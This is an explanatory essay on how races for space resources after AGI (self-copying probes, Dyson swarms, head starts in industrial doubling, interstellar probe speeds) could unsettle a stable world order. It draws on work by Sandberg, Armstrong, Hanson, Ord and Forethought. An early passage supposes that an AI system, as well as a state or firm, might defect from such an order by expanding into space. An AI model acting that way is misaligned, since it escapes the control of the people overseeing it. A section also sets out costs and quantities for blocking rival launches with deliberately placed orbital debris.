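# Space Resource Races and the Stability of Post-AGI Worlds

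## What a settled post-AGI order is and why space could unsettle it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. A post-AGI world is one where such systems, and the robots they design, do most of the thinking and making. Writers who imagine that world often expect its politics to settle eventually, either because one government dominates, because the great powers sign a treaty, or because several strong states find that none of them can gain by attacking the others.

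Those outcomes mostly concern who gets what on Earth. Almost all the energy and matter within reach lies elsewhere, nobody owns it, and self-copying machines could in principle take it. So a country, a company or an AI system might gain more by leaving the arrangement and expanding into space than by staying in it. Economists and philosophers have worked on parts of this problem since the 1990s, often while studying other questions, such as why we have found no aliens.

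### Three settled orders, and how a member leaves one

A settled order is an arrangement of power after AGI that its members expect to last and that none of them is trying to overturn. Even a tyranny counts if everyone has stopped resisting it. Defection means leaving the settled order by expanding into space without the others' agreement, so an ordinary war on Earth does not count as defection.

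In the simplest case, a single world authority holds all the serious weapons and the most capable AI. It has no outside rival, so any defector has to come from within, such as a province, a mining company, or a settlement that left with permission and then stopped responding to it.

In the second case, two powers, say the United States and China, agree to divide what they have, cap certain technologies and inspect each other. Each keeps the agreement because it expects the other to notice a breach and respond. In the third case, there is no treaty, and a dozen states, and perhaps some firms, live at peace because each is strong enough that an attacker would lose more than it gained. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a version of this further in the future, with several owners of solar power around the Sun in a "peaceful equilibrium".

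In these cases, members comply mostly because they expect a response to an attack or to cheating on Earth. A launch to an empty asteroid is not an attack on anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how this gap might let a country reach a dominant position through growth alone, without aggression and without breaking any international norm.

### Probes, swarms and first possession

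A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds industry and copies of itself from material at its destination. Engineers often call it a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, whose theory of self-copying machines it draws on. The sender has to supply very little, because the probes make the rest. If one probe's numbers double 38 times, there are about 270 billion probes, more than the roughly 250 billion stars that Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) count in the Milky Way in *Eternity in six hours*. The required size of the first probe is a guess. Armstrong and Sandberg take 500 tons as an upper bound, from a detailed 1980 design by Robert Freitas. Their working figure is 30 grams, partly because an acorn weighs about a gram and can use sunlight to grow a tree that makes more acorns. Nobody has built such a probe. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) surveyed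 earlier designs and found none that engineers could have manufactured with the technology of the time.

A Dyson swarm is a very large number of solar collectors orbiting a star and capturing much of its output. The collectors are separate objects rather than a solid shell, so a builder can start small and add more. In a talk, Armstrong assumed that half of Mercury's mass is usable and calculated that, spread over a sphere the size of Mercury's orbit, it would form a layer about half a millimetre thick. That is plenty, since most of the swarm would be mirrors concentrating sunlight. Geometry is a bigger obstacle than material because, as Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) points out, only so many belts of collectors fit around a star before their orbits cross. This constrains a complete swarm much more than a sparse one, but a sparse one may be enough in a contest between rivals, because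 its owner can use the power to make more collectors or launch probes.

First possession is the rule that an unclaimed resource belongs to whoever takes it first. For distant stars, it describes what happens when nobody can enforce another rule. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, a model of how interstellar settlement spreads, assumes that whoever lands first owns the place, because property rights are hard to enforce against craft moving at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Closer to Earth, some law already applies. The Outer Space Treaty bans national appropriation of outer space "by means of use or occupation", and many people read it as a ban on mining, but United States law permits companies to mine asteroids.

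### How much lies outside

*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) is the best short account of the quantities, and the table gives Ord's estimates of the power available at each scale. "Affectable universe" is his name for everything that a signal or craft leaving Earth today could ever reach. It has an edge because the expansion of space carries the farthest galaxies away too fast for even light to reach them.

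| Source of power | Watts | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Human energy use | about 1.2 × 10¹³ | |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ | over 10,000 times |
| The Sun | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2 billion times |
| The Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | 100 billion times |
| The affectable universe | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 1 billion times |

Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's output. Two powers that split Earth's sunlight evenly by treaty would get 10¹⁷ watts each. If one of them quietly captured a millionth of the Sun's output, it would have 4 × 10²⁰ watts, or 4,000 times its treaty share.

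There are so many stars beyond the Sun that errors of a factor of ten hardly matter. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, uses 10¹⁰ stars for the galaxy and 10²² for the reachable universe. His paper with Armstrong gives a count 25 times higher for the galaxy, and Ord's range for the affectable universe is 10²¹ to 10²³ stars, spread over some 20 billion galaxies. Speed matters much more than these discrepancies. A craft limited to a tenth of the speed of light reaches a tenth as far, and since volume grows with the cube of distance, it reaches a thousandth as much matter, which is still about 20 million galaxies.

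Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about six hours of the Sun's output would supply enough energy to begin settling the whole reachable universe. On Ord's figures, an actor confined to the sunlight that falls on Earth would need more than a million years to collect as much. Only an actor that already has a Dyson swarm could collect that energy quickly, which is one reason a contest over the Sun might come before any contest over the stars.

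### The argument in four premises

Put as baldly as possible, the case that space could unsettle a post-AGI order runs like this:

1. The resources outside the order dwarf those it divides.
2. An actor that starts earlier or spends more wins a larger share of them.
3. What an actor takes, it keeps.
4. The others cannot see and answer an early launch in time, nor can they pay the launcher enough to refrain.

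Therefore some actor gains by expanding first, and the order lasts only as long as nobody acts on this.

The claim about scale looks the safest. Ord cautions that dark matter and the thin gas between galaxies make up 98% of all matter, and that nobody has much idea how to use either, but the comparison holds even if we count only starlight. The figures cannot show how much anyone would want a billion times more than they already have. This matters because an actor whose wishes a treaty can satisfy has little reason to break it.

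Starting earlier and spending more are separate advantages that different actors may hold. An early start matters most where growth compounds, as it would in a space industry that uses each new collector to build the next. *3 stages* suggests, in the discussion below the post, that a state far behind the leading economy could overtake it by getting to the Sun first. Wealth matters most over long distances. In Sandberg's simplest result, the richer of two groups wins outright because it can send the same probes to the same stars and use its extra energy to make them faster, so the poorer group has to rely on surprise.

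Forethought raises the possibility that a country with 60% of the world economy might get about 60% of the solar system, especially if its rivals saw what was coming. This weakens the argument because space would then not change the ranking of powers, but it could still make that ranking permanent. Suppose a country produces 90% of world output because it is temporarily ahead in technology. On Earth the others would eventually catch up, but if the country had used its lead to claim 90% of the solar system, it would stay ahead for good. On this view, a leader who expects to lose the lead has a reason to go soon, even if going first brings no bonus.

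Most of the literature assumes the third premise. Sandberg stipulates that claimed resources are inviolable because owners able to turn matter into energy could destroy what they hold rather than surrender it, so an invader would use a lot of resources and gain nothing. He notes that this deterrent fails against an invader who wants something other than resources. If it fails more widely, an early arrival would own a star only until somebody stronger came along, and there would be no reason to hurry.

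The sources disagree most openly about detection. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes a launcher who passes for an ordinary asteroid miner for years, with collectors a few millimetres thick turned so that telescopes on Earth cannot pick them out. It gives only about a 20% chance that anyone could manage this, and then not for long. A commenter thinks even that is generous, since closing the technological gap quickly would take a research effort larger than the Apollo programme, "the opposite of discreet". That is a good objection for the present, but it is weaker in a world where AGI has already closed the gap and asteroid mining is routine. Once a launcher is well away, the problem becomes catching up. In a mailing-list message of March 1998, Hanson put the cost of catching settlers who slip ahead of the rest as roughly exponential in the size of their lead.

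The remaining option is for the others to pay the launcher to stay. They could offer a lot, since they stand to lose a lot. But the launcher could take the money and launch a year later, and the others could stop paying once the launcher's chance had gone. Bargaining theorists call this a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it once its power has grown.

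If even one actor finds expansion worthwhile, the rest have to take that actor into account. A state with no interest in the stars might launch because it suspects its neighbour of preparing to. The urgency comes entirely from other actors, because the physical losses from waiting are small. Ord calculates that the affectable universe shrinks by about one part in 5 billion each year, so waiting a million years would put about one part in 5,000 of it out of reach. If all the members of an order could trust each other to wait, they could think for a very long time and lose very little. Hanson (2008), considering the settlers, similarly says that whether the frontier turns into a free-for-all depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during one crucial era.

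### Two different harms

One risk is that the defector wins. Forethought estimates that an actor who grabbed the solar system would control more than 99.9% of its resources, and could plausibly go on to control everything beyond it. This could happen without violence, and the other members of the order would keep their territory and laws but lose their influence. The harm here is the concentration of power, and it could involve very little waste, because a single owner with no rivals has no need to rush.

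The other harm is that everybody races and uses up much of the prize. Hanson calls this burning the cosmic commons, where the commons are the stars and galaxies that nobody yet owns. In a thought experiment on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), two neighbouring civilisations set out at about the same time. The Eudaimonians turn star systems into places where large numbers of people lead happy lives, while the Locusts care only about spreading as fast as possible. Even if neither dominates the other, much of the commons could go to slightly faster travel instead of worthwhile lives. Sandberg doubts that speed alone would consume much, because even very fast launches use little energy relative to the space they open up. He does expect major waste if settlers lose contact with one another before they have agreed on decent ground rules.

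Domination by one actor and a wasteful race probably arise under opposite conditions. When one actor is far ahead and everyone knows it, the rest have little reason to put resources into a race they will lose, so the leader can dominate with little effort. When several actors are nearly equal, none is likely to dominate, and each has the strongest reason to spend heavily on a small edge. Keeping the great powers in balance, which seems the obvious protection against a takeover, could therefore make a wasteful race more likely. *3 stages* opposes both outcomes. It argues that a lone winner would probably do something awful, and it puts about 90% confidence on unchecked competition for the galaxy being a moral catastrophe. These are one person's judgements, though the worry about the second outcome is widely shared among people who have tried to model it.

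### Theory and calculation

The evidence for all four premises consists of theory and calculation, because nobody has observed a race for the stars, a self-replicating probe or a Dyson swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg use a method they call exploratory engineering. They ask which machines known physics permits, and then whether future people could plausibly build them, and they admit that the first question is much easier than the second. To get from the first to the second, they assume that humans will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and that any task that can be performed can be automated. Hanson derives his conclusions about settlers from assumptions about how settlement works, and there are no space settlers to check them against. Forethought describes its post as speculative and its conclusions as lightly held.

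The current space race is much smaller. According to the Belfer Center at Harvard, it is most intense at the Moon's south pole, where the United States and China are competing to reach ground that probably holds water ice. The first to arrive may gain prestige, an operational advantage and some influence over who gets access later.

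## Head starts inside the Solar System

Reaching the Moon's south pole six months before a rival gives a lead of about six months, because nothing anyone can land there today can build copies of itself. With self-copying industry, an early lead would grow as the industry grew, and its size would depend on how many times the leader's industry doubled before any rival's started.

Suppose two actors begin with identical seeds, and the industry of each doubles in a time *d*. If one starts earlier by a lead *L*, its industry is 2^(L/d) times as large as the other's for as long as both keep doubling. A one-year lead gives a factor of 2 if industry doubles every year, and 2^12, or 4,096, if it doubles every month.

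Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the economics of advanced AI, described the monthly case in a two-part interview with Rob Wiblin in 2024. He imagined a state releasing robotic machinery that doubles twelve times in a year. If the other powers were a year or so behind, the first mover's robots might already be on the Moon and the asteroids. The latecomers would have far less equipment and could not dislodge them, and Shulman thought the gap could last indefinitely.

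| Doubling time | Leader's size relative to its rival, after a one-year lead | Leader's share of a stock that both use up |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 times | 67% |
| 6 months | 4 times | 80% |
| 3 months | 16 times | 94% |
| 1 month | 4,096 times | 99.98% |

The last column matters because neither actor can keep doubling forever. If both mine the same asteroids until none are left, each gets a share proportional to its size, and under first possession that share is final. If each has its own half of the asteroids instead, the leader uses up its half and stops, the rival uses up the other half a year later, and they finish equal. Borders already divide most of the Earth this way, but nobody has divided the asteroids.

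A latecomer can catch up by starting with more equipment or better machines. Starting with 16 times as much equipment as the leader did cancels a lead of four doublings. If the leader's industry doubles every twelve months and the rival's every nine, a one-year lead disappears four years after the leader began, provided there is still material left to mine.

### How fast could industry double?

Estimates of the doubling time differ by a factor of fifty or more. Tom Davidson, writing for the research group Forethought, put it at about a year soon after AGI, and later added that faster doubling now seemed more plausible to him. The introduction to the first half of Shulman's 80,000 Hours interview, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, calls doubling every few months possibly conservative, since some complex organisms copy themselves in days. *The Industrial Explosion*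 takes the argument from biology further, treating days or weeks as a reasonable limit on how fast robots could double. A commenter thought even that too slow for a superintelligence. The comparison with biology is limited, though, because insects do not have to make computer chips or work in a vacuum.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* also gives reasons to expect physical industry to speed up later than AI research. It guesses that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years and AI algorithms every year or less, and that robots take longer to build new robots than AI systems take to improve their successors.

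The seed could be small. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2013), an engineering paper on lunar manufacturing, models a programme that ends with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots. With faster manufacturing, and 41 tonnes launched to the Moon in total, it could end with as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment, which is eight doublings more, and 100,000 robots. In the model, this industry reaches millions of times the industrial capacity of the United States within another few decades, with no further investment. The paper calls this reasonable over a wide range of assumptions but says that it needs further analysis.

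### Taking Mercury apart

The most detailed timetable comes from Armstrong and Sandberg, who asked how quickly automated machines could turn Mercury into a Dyson swarm. The plan is in their 2013 preprint, and the journal version cut the section containing it from eight pages to a paragraph. It rests on five assumptions:

- The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface.
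- Collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch as useful energy on the planet.
- A tenth of that energy lifts material into space, at about nine megajoules per kilogram. The rest goes on processing, or is lost.
- Turning the material into collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years.
- Half of the planet is suitable for making collectors.

Each new collector sends energy back to Mercury, where it is used to lift material for more collectors. Armstrong said in a talk that we could perhaps build the seed in 15 years "if the entire world felt like it". Nothing visible happens for the first five years after that. Then the first generation of collectors switches on and power jumps. Later generations gradually overlap, and growth becomes smoothly exponential. Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass leaving in the last four years.

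Despite the five-year delay, the swarm in the plan has a doubling time of well under a year. At Mercury's distance, a square metre of collector receives about 9,160 watts. After the assumed losses, roughly 305 watts go into launching material, enough for about 1,070 kilograms a year. Half of this is usable, and a square metre of swarm takes 3.9 kilograms, so each square metre supplies enough material for about 136 more every year. Because those arrive five years late, the long-run growth rate *r* satisfies r·e^(5r) = 136, which gives *r* ≈ 0.99 per year and a doubling time of about eight and a half months.

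A one-year lead in this plan is therefore worth a factor of about 2.7. Collector efficiency has little effect on the doubling time, so an actor gains more from faster factories than from better panels. If every collector delivered half as much energy, the doubling time would rise only to nine and a half months, whereas halving the five-year delay would bring it below five months.

The plan's weak point is getting the energy back to Mercury. One reader pointed out that mirrors could focus at most about 10^15 watts onto so small a target, whereas the plan calls for around 10^24. One of the two authors replied that they had assumed conversion to electricity or microwave beams, which mirrors' optical limits do not affect. Heat would still be a problem. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, an essay responding to the paper, calculates that if the Sun's whole output ended up as heat in Mercury,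 the surface would reach 97,000 kelvin, while the most heat-resistant material known melts at about 4,000.

If the launch machinery could somehow run at 4,000 kelvin, the essay's formula gives about 50 years to lift all of Mercury, because the surface cannot radiate heat away any faster. At 2,000 kelvin, around where the planet's rock and iron melt, it gives about 850 years. This heat limit is a good objection to the 31-year figure, but a much weaker objection to the idea of a decisive head start, because it only takes effect about two decades in. A planet at 2,000 kelvin radiates more than 300 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth, so anyone held up by this limit would already have an enormous amount of energy to use elsewhere.

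Asteroids are the obvious next place, since they are cold, scattered and easy to leave. The asteroid belt has less than a hundredth of Mercury's mass, but a swarm can be light. An iron film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, spread over a sphere the size of Mercury's orbit, would have about a seventh of the belt's mass, not counting supporting struts. One of the paper's authors has since come to prefer similar lightweight foils.

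### The mining firm that drifts into dominance

The forum post on three stages of competition considers a swarm built from asteroids, and gives a subjective estimate of 20 to 60 years to complete it. In the post's example, the first mover has about five times as much energy as the second after about 36 years. At the Mercury plan's pace, a lead of around 20 months would be enough to produce the same fivefold advantage.

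The post also estimates the cost of catching up. An initial array of collectors grows about 80-fold during four years of feedback and 150-fold during five. If a firm or a country spends 500 million dollars on the initial array and a rival only notices four years later, the rival has to spend 40 billion dollars to draw level, and it might not be able to build and launch that much hardware at any price. A great power could find 40 billion dollars, so the rival's position is less hopeless than the post suggests, at least if money can buy launches quickly. After ten years at the same rate, catching up would cost more than 11 trillion dollars.

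The post incorrectly states that 0.1% of a Dyson swarm would generate 700 million times more energy than Earth. A thousandth of the Sun's output is 4 × 10^23 watts, which is about 2 million times the sunlight that Earth intercepts and about 33 billion times what humans use. The 700 million figure is probably for a complete swarm, which would deliver roughly that multiple of Earth's sunlight at one-third efficiency. The error does not weaken the argument, since a rival with 2 million times Earth's sunlight would still be dominant.

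The post doubts that several owners could share the Sun because they can shade one another. Anyone can build closer in, between the Sun and a rival's collectors, and a collector at half the distance needs only a quarter of the area to block the same light. But it also receives four times the heat per square metre, so rivals would keep building closer in until somebody's collectors melt or cannot shed their heat. The owner with the best heat-resistant design then has an advantage, even if it did not start first.

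In the post's most plausible scenario, a takeover happens without a conspiracy. Transformative AI arrives in 2030 and makes robots cheap. Countries build lunar bases, the American view that companies may sell what they mine prevails, and one or two firms come to dominate asteroid mining. They own most of the refineries in space and hold claims to a great many asteroids. One of them makes the sensible business decision to build solar panels from its own material to power more mining. By then it has a lead of about five years, so by the post's multiplier a latecomer would need 150 times the initial investment. It is hard to say at which point the takeover became inevitable, a question the post leaves to the reader.

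SpaceX already has plans that resemble the middle of this scenario. According to eWeek's *SpaceX Envisions Robots Building AI Satellite Factories on the Moon*, the company's investor materials describe lunar factories where humanoid robots would make AI satellites. The company could extract aluminium, titanium and silicon from lunar soil, and an electromagnetic launcher would send the satellites into space without rockets. But the chips would still come from Earth, so this industry could not double faster than its suppliers there, and other governments could stop it by cutting off the supply.

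### Would anyone wait a year?

A commenter on the forum post agreed that a one-year gap would be decisive, and for that reason doubted it would happen. Machines that can copy themselves on an asteroid can presumably do so on Earth, so everyone who has them will already be growing as fast as possible. Choosing not to grow for a year would be like the United States choosing not to grow its economy for a century.

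The post's author replied that a weaker country could still get to the Sun first. It might already own mining equipment in space, its rivals might be too busy trying to survive, or it might make an investment that everyone else considered reckless.

Both may be right, depending on how growth on Earth compares with growth in space. If industry doubles equally fast in both places, a country that builds on Earth for a year and then ships up a larger seed loses only the cost of the extra launches. Moving into space early gives an advantage when industry doubles faster there, when Earth is running out of room for industry, or when rockets are too scarce to send a larger seed quickly.

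Energy use on Earth would reach its limit fairly soon. Shulman takes 5 or 10% of incoming sunlight as close to the most energy we could use on Earth, since all of it ends up as heat that the planet must radiate away. The 10% figure is about 1,700 times present human use, or 11 doublings. Reaching the Sun's full output would take another 34. Growth on Earth would reach the 10% limit in about a decade with yearly doubling, and in less than a year with monthly doubling. After that, only those who already have industry in space could keep growing.

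Secrecy is the other way to get a year's lead. The post suggests mining asteroids on the far side of the Sun, where its glare hides them from Earth, or keeping the finished collectors beside an asteroid and claiming that they power the mine. A telescope stationed elsewhere around the Sun would reveal the hidden mining, and inspectors might see through the cover story. The benefit again depends on the doubling time. At the Mercury plan's pace, two hidden years allow sevenfold growth. If industry doubles every month, three hidden months allow eightfold growth, so a cover story would only have to last that long.

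### From 60% of the world economy to 90% of the Solar System

Davidson asks whether one country could outgrow all the others combined, and gives two routes. One is accelerating growth. If AI and robots do all the work, a country can spend its output directly on more workers, so larger economies might grow faster than smaller ones. His example is the formula Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is starting output and *k* is a constant. On this curve the ratio between a larger and a smaller economy rises over time, whereas with ordinary doubling it stays fixed. If one country begins with 60% of output and the rest of the world with 40%, that country has 90% by the time it has grown sixteenfold.

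Trade weakens this, because the countries left out could form a bloc that grows as one economy. So the leader needs more than half of world output to begin with. Davidson thinks the United States could get there if AI raised its share about eightfold, as industrialisation once did for Britain. He takes copying to be the most serious objection. Other countries could buy, steal or take apart the leader's inventions, and American companies would compete to sell to them. He expects much of the new robot manufacturing to take place outside the United States even if American AI is far ahead, because most factories and workers are elsewhere. Blocking all of this would take a large and unusually well-coordinated effort.

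The other route is to grab new resources in space, which could at least make a temporary lead permanent. Davidson leaves open whether it could also enlarge the lead, so that a country with 60% of world output takes more than 90% of the Solar System. Other countries might allow this if the leader credibly promised to respect their sovereignty, or the race might disproportionately reward the first mover.

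By the doubling formula, turning a 60–40 split into a 90–10 split takes 2.6 doublings, because the ratio between the two shares has to rise sixfold, from 1.5 to 9. The leader needs to start 31 months early with yearly doubling, or about 11 weeks early with monthly doubling. If everybody starts on the same day, with seeds in proportion to their economies, the leader keeps its 60%. A head start can also help the weaker side, since the country with 40% has to start only a little over half a doubling time early to draw level. The answer to Davidson's question therefore depends on whether the richest actor is also the earliest, and whether the others can follow promptly.

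He is not sure that space matters much to the outcome. In a comment on the forum post, he guessed that Earth has enough room for accelerating growth to give someone a decisive advantage before anyone goes to space. The post's author gives this possibility considerable weight, and estimates that events on Earth determine about 70% of the long-term future, the contest for the Sun about 30%, and the contest for other stars almost nothing. An energy budget of 11 doublings leaves room for one country to pull far ahead, and better technology would add to it, though the leader might still need space to make its lead last.

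### Closing the sky with debris

A leader could lengthen its lead by preventing others from launching. Fin Moorhouse examines this strategy in Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025). The leader would first set up machines in space that could grow without further help from Earth, then fill low Earth orbit with fine debris. Each month that the debris blocked launches would add a month to *L*, so with monthly doubling, each month of delay would double the leader's advantage.

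Moorhouse calculates the expected number of fatal collisions for a departing rocket as E = nσvT, where *n* is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, σ is the rocket's cross-section, *v* is its speed relative to the debris and *T* is the time it spends among them, about 500 seconds. The chance of getting through is e^(−E). At present levels of debris he expects one loss in about 2 million launches. Kessler syndrome, a runaway process in which collisions create fragments that cause more collisions, would wreck satellites because they stay in orbit for years, but he estimates that even on very pessimistic assumptions about 78% of departing rockets would get through.

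Deliberate debris is more dangerous because the attacker can choose grains about a millimetre across, which are too small to track but large enough to destroy a rocket. Moorhouse calculates that 6,000 tons would cause an average of ten fatal collisions per launch, so someone would need about 15,000 attempts for an even chance of getting one rocket through. With 60,000 tons there would be 100 collisions per launch, and no feasible number of attempts would be enough. Launching the smaller load would cost 6 billion dollars at roughly present prices, and launching the larger would cost 60 billion. After 15 years of falling prices, the smaller load might cost 180 million dollars to launch, and about 40 flights of SpaceX's Starship could carry it.

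These totals assume that every grain is the ideal size and every hit is fatal, and Moorhouse expects the real requirement to be 10 to 1,000 times larger. The attacker would also have to keep replenishing the debris, since small particles soon fall out of orbit. Shielding also favours the rockets, because the number of attempts needed rises exponentially with the number of collisions, while the protection needed rises only in proportion. A shield that stops 99% of grains would reduce 100 collisions to one.

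A Whipple shield, a thin outer sheet with a gap behind it, shatters each grain into a cloud that spreads over the wall underneath. Moorhouse estimates that the wall would need to be about 0.7 centimetres of aluminium, or ten tons for a rocket the size of a Falcon 9, whose tanks are already about half a centimetre thick. If the grains did not shatter, the wall would need to be 4.6 centimetres thick and weigh 75 tons, on a rocket that weighs 30 tons empty. An attacker might be able to design grains that don't shatter. Moorhouse does not know how hard this would be, but still thinks the rockets are more likely than not to win.

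Other countries would also see thousands of tons of sand going up, and could sabotage the launch sites or rush out craft of their own. An attacker based on the Moon would be harder to reach, and lifting rock from there takes less than a tenth of the energy than from Earth. But rock thrown towards Earth would have to brake against the upper atmosphere to settle into low orbit. That would take 10 or 20 passes over three to six months, and Moorhouse expects almost all the loose sand to be lost on the way. Steerable containers would solve that problem, but the attacker would have to build and fly as many vehicles as before.

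His analysis leaves out sabotaging launch sites and shooting down rockets as they climb, either of which he thinks could be far more effective than debris. He also doubts that a leader would have to block anyone, since outgrowing the others might be enough.

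## Who reaches distant stars first

A latecomer may find the asteroid belt already taken but could still be first to a star a thousand light years away, because on a trip that long a faster probe has time to overtake earlier ones. The winner therefore depends on speed as well as launch date, and speed depends on how much energy the sender can put behind each probe.

Sandberg works this out for groups with mature technology, meaning they can automate anything that happens in nature and turn matter completely into energy. Current engineering is far from this. Bailer-Jones (2026), in *The Physics of Interstellar Travel*, calculates that reaching Proxima Centauri, the nearest star, in 50 years would require traveling at 8.5% of the speed of light. That is about 1,500 times as fast as Voyager 1, and he considers it well beyond our capabilities. Sandberg's results apply to a contest that starts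 after AGI has closed most of that gap.

### How mass becomes speed

Suppose a group owns a mass *R*. It makes a fraction *f* into probes of mass *m*, giving it *fR/m* probes, and converts the rest into energy to accelerate them.

The energy a probe needs depends on its Lorentz factor, γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²), which is 1 at rest and grows without limit as the speed v approaches c. A probe's kinetic energy is (γ − 1) times its rest energy, mc². Accelerating all the probes therefore takes (γ − 1)fRc², and the group has (1 − f)Rc² available. Setting the two equal gives γ = 1/f and v = c√(1 − f²).

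| Share of mass made into probes | γ | Speed | Years to cross 100,000 light years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 0.436c | 229,400 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.866c | 115,500 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.995c | 100,500 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.99995c | 100,005 |

A group that goes from 50% to 10% gives up four-fifths of its probes and saves about 15,000 years. If it goes on to 1%, it gives up nine-tenths of the remaining probes and saves another 500 years.

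Probe speed depends heavily on how completely matter is converted into energy. Hydrogen fusion releases only about 0.7% of the fuel's rest energy. At that efficiency, a group that splits its mass evenly between probes and fuel reaches 0.12c, and it would have to use 99% of its mass as fuel to reach 0.81c.

Sandberg also considers how to divide energy between near and far targets when the aim is to reach everything as early as possible. Energy spent on reaching nearby stars early is better spent on distant ones, so he makes each probe's speed proportional to the distance it travels, and all the probes arrive at the same time. The farthest probes can then approach the speed of light if the group makes about 27% of its mass into probes, with γ averaging 3.7. One solar system's worth of mass could send about 5 × 10¹⁹ kilograms of probes to each of 10¹⁰ stars in the galaxy, or 54 million kilograms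 to each of the 10²² stars in the reachable universe. Sandberg's figure for the reachable universe is a tenth of that, apparently by mistake, but either amount is far more than a 30-gram probe requires.

### Braking, dust and heat

Equipment at home can supply the energy to launch a probe, but the probe has to stop before it can settle anything, and if it brakes with a rocket, it has to carry the fuel all the way. Sandberg gives the minimum mass at launch as the payload multiplied by e^((c/u)·artanh(v/c)), where *v* is the probe's speed before braking and *u* is the speed of the exhaust. With an ideal engine that emits only light, the multiplier is 3.7 at γ = 2 and about 20 at γ = 10.

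Engines with slower exhaust need much more fuel. For fusion, Sandberg assumes an exhaust speed of 0.119c, which gives a multiplier of about 100 for a probe braking from 0.5c, 10,000 from 0.8c and 64,000 from γ = 2. At γ = 2, a 30-gram payload would need a two-tonne probe. For fission, with an exhaust speed of 0.04c, the multiplier at γ = 2 is about 200 trillion.

Some ways of stopping a probe need little or no fuel. Bailer-Jones describes magnetic sails that brake against the charged particles between stars, but they would be tens or hundreds of kilometres across and weigh tonnes. They are too large and heavy for the gram-scale sails that engineers hope to push with lasers, so those sails would fly past their targets. Over intergalactic distances, the expansion of space slows a probe without using fuel, but a probe that relies on this arrives later.

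Dust is harder to assess because the speed limit it sets depends on how many heavy grains there are, and estimates of that vary enormously. Sandberg's limit is the speed at which a single grain would carry enough energy to break every chemical bond in the probe, about 66 megajoules per kilogram for diamond. If the probe has to survive a 2.5-microgram grain, a 30-gram probe can go no faster than about 0.13c, and a probe needs a mass of at least 3.4 kilograms to reach γ = 2. Typical interstellar grains are more than a million times lighter and would not constrain either probe. On Sandberg's figures, a probe that crosses the whole Milky Way should expect to hit an object between 7,000 and 20 million times as wide as the median grain it meets over one Earth–Sun distance.

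The number of spacecraft needed for one to get through rises exponentially with the expected number of fatal collisions per craft, as it does for rockets flying through debris. Because that expected number grows with distance, a few spares are enough below a certain distance, but no practical number is enough well beyond it.

Shielding estimates exist only for fairly slow probes. Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues (2016) calculate in *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium* that, at 0.2c, dust wears away about half a millimetre of a craft's surface by the time it has swept up roughly a seventh of the gas on the way to Alpha Centauri. Bailer-Jones thinks that about a centimetre of graphite or quartz would stop all but the largest grains at 0.05c to 0.1c, though nobody has done experiments at those speeds. According to *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar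 flight* (2020), there is no theory of how a grain damages a shield at speeds closer to that of light.

Gas in the probe's path acts as a beam of protons. Sandberg calculates that it delivers 46 kilowatts to each square metre of the probe's front at γ = 2, and about 150 at γ = 3. A cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at γ = 12, whereas a metre-long rod with a front of one square centimetre could go up to γ = 96. *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight* (Yurtsever and Wilkinson, 2015) puts the safe speed within a galaxy below γ = 1.3, or about 0.64c, where collisions between protons begin to produce new particles. Sandberg thinks a thick shield could cope with this at modest γ. Either way, there is probably some practical top speed below *c*, which changes who arrives first.

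### When one side is richer

If two groups send equal numbers of identical probes to the same stars, each group's γ is proportional to its resources *R*, because γ = *R*/(*Nm*) for *N* probes of mass *m*. If the poorer group reaches γ = 2, a rival with twice the resources reaches γ = 4 and crosses 1,000 light years in 1,033 years instead of 1,155. Even a 51% to 49% split puts the richer group's probes more than 14 years ahead over that distance. Under a rule of first possession, the richer group takes every star, which is much harsher for the poorer group than the proportional division one might expect for the asteroids.

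The result requires that each side can see the other's plans. If it can't, the poorer group may concentrate on fewer stars. A group with a third of its rival's resources can send faster probes than its rival's if it aims at less than a third as many stars. If the rival knew which stars the group had chosen, it could move energy towards them and still arrive first, while putting off some of its other targets. Sandberg concludes that secrecy and random choice of targets will matter.

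An actor could also use stealth to launch early, but slower probes would need a long head start. A probe at 0.55c would have to leave about 120 years earlier to beat one at 0.83c over 200 light years, and about 60,000 years earlier over 100,000 light years. Hiding a launch for a few years would gain very little, unless nobody noticed it until the probes had landed. Hiding the destinations looks more useful. Sandberg does mention that a big enough head start could let an actor settle too far away for rivals ever to follow.

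A top speed helps the poorer group. Once both sides' probes travel as fast as dust or heat allows, extra energy doesn't make them faster, and each launch has a chance of winning because the rival's probe may fail or arrive slightly later. Sandberg gives this chance as R₁/R₂, but he presumably means the share R₁/(R₁ + R₂), since R₁/R₂ exceeds 1 for the richer side. A group with 40% of the resources would then win about 40% of the contested stars, whereas it would win none without a speed limit.

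Under the lottery, a probe with a high chance of failure may still be worth launching for a group that would otherwise get nothing. The richer group can use its surplus to secure the safe targets, leaving the risky ones to the poorer group. Leaving first is also most tempting in this case, because a probe keeps its full lead over a later one with the same top speed.

### Collecting fuel next door

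In another of Sandberg's examples, one group has 80% of a solar system's resources and its rival has 20%. Both want to reach a destination 200 light years away. The richer group launches at once at 0.83c and arrives after 240 years. If the poorer group also launched at once, it could travel at only 0.55c and would arrive after 361 years.

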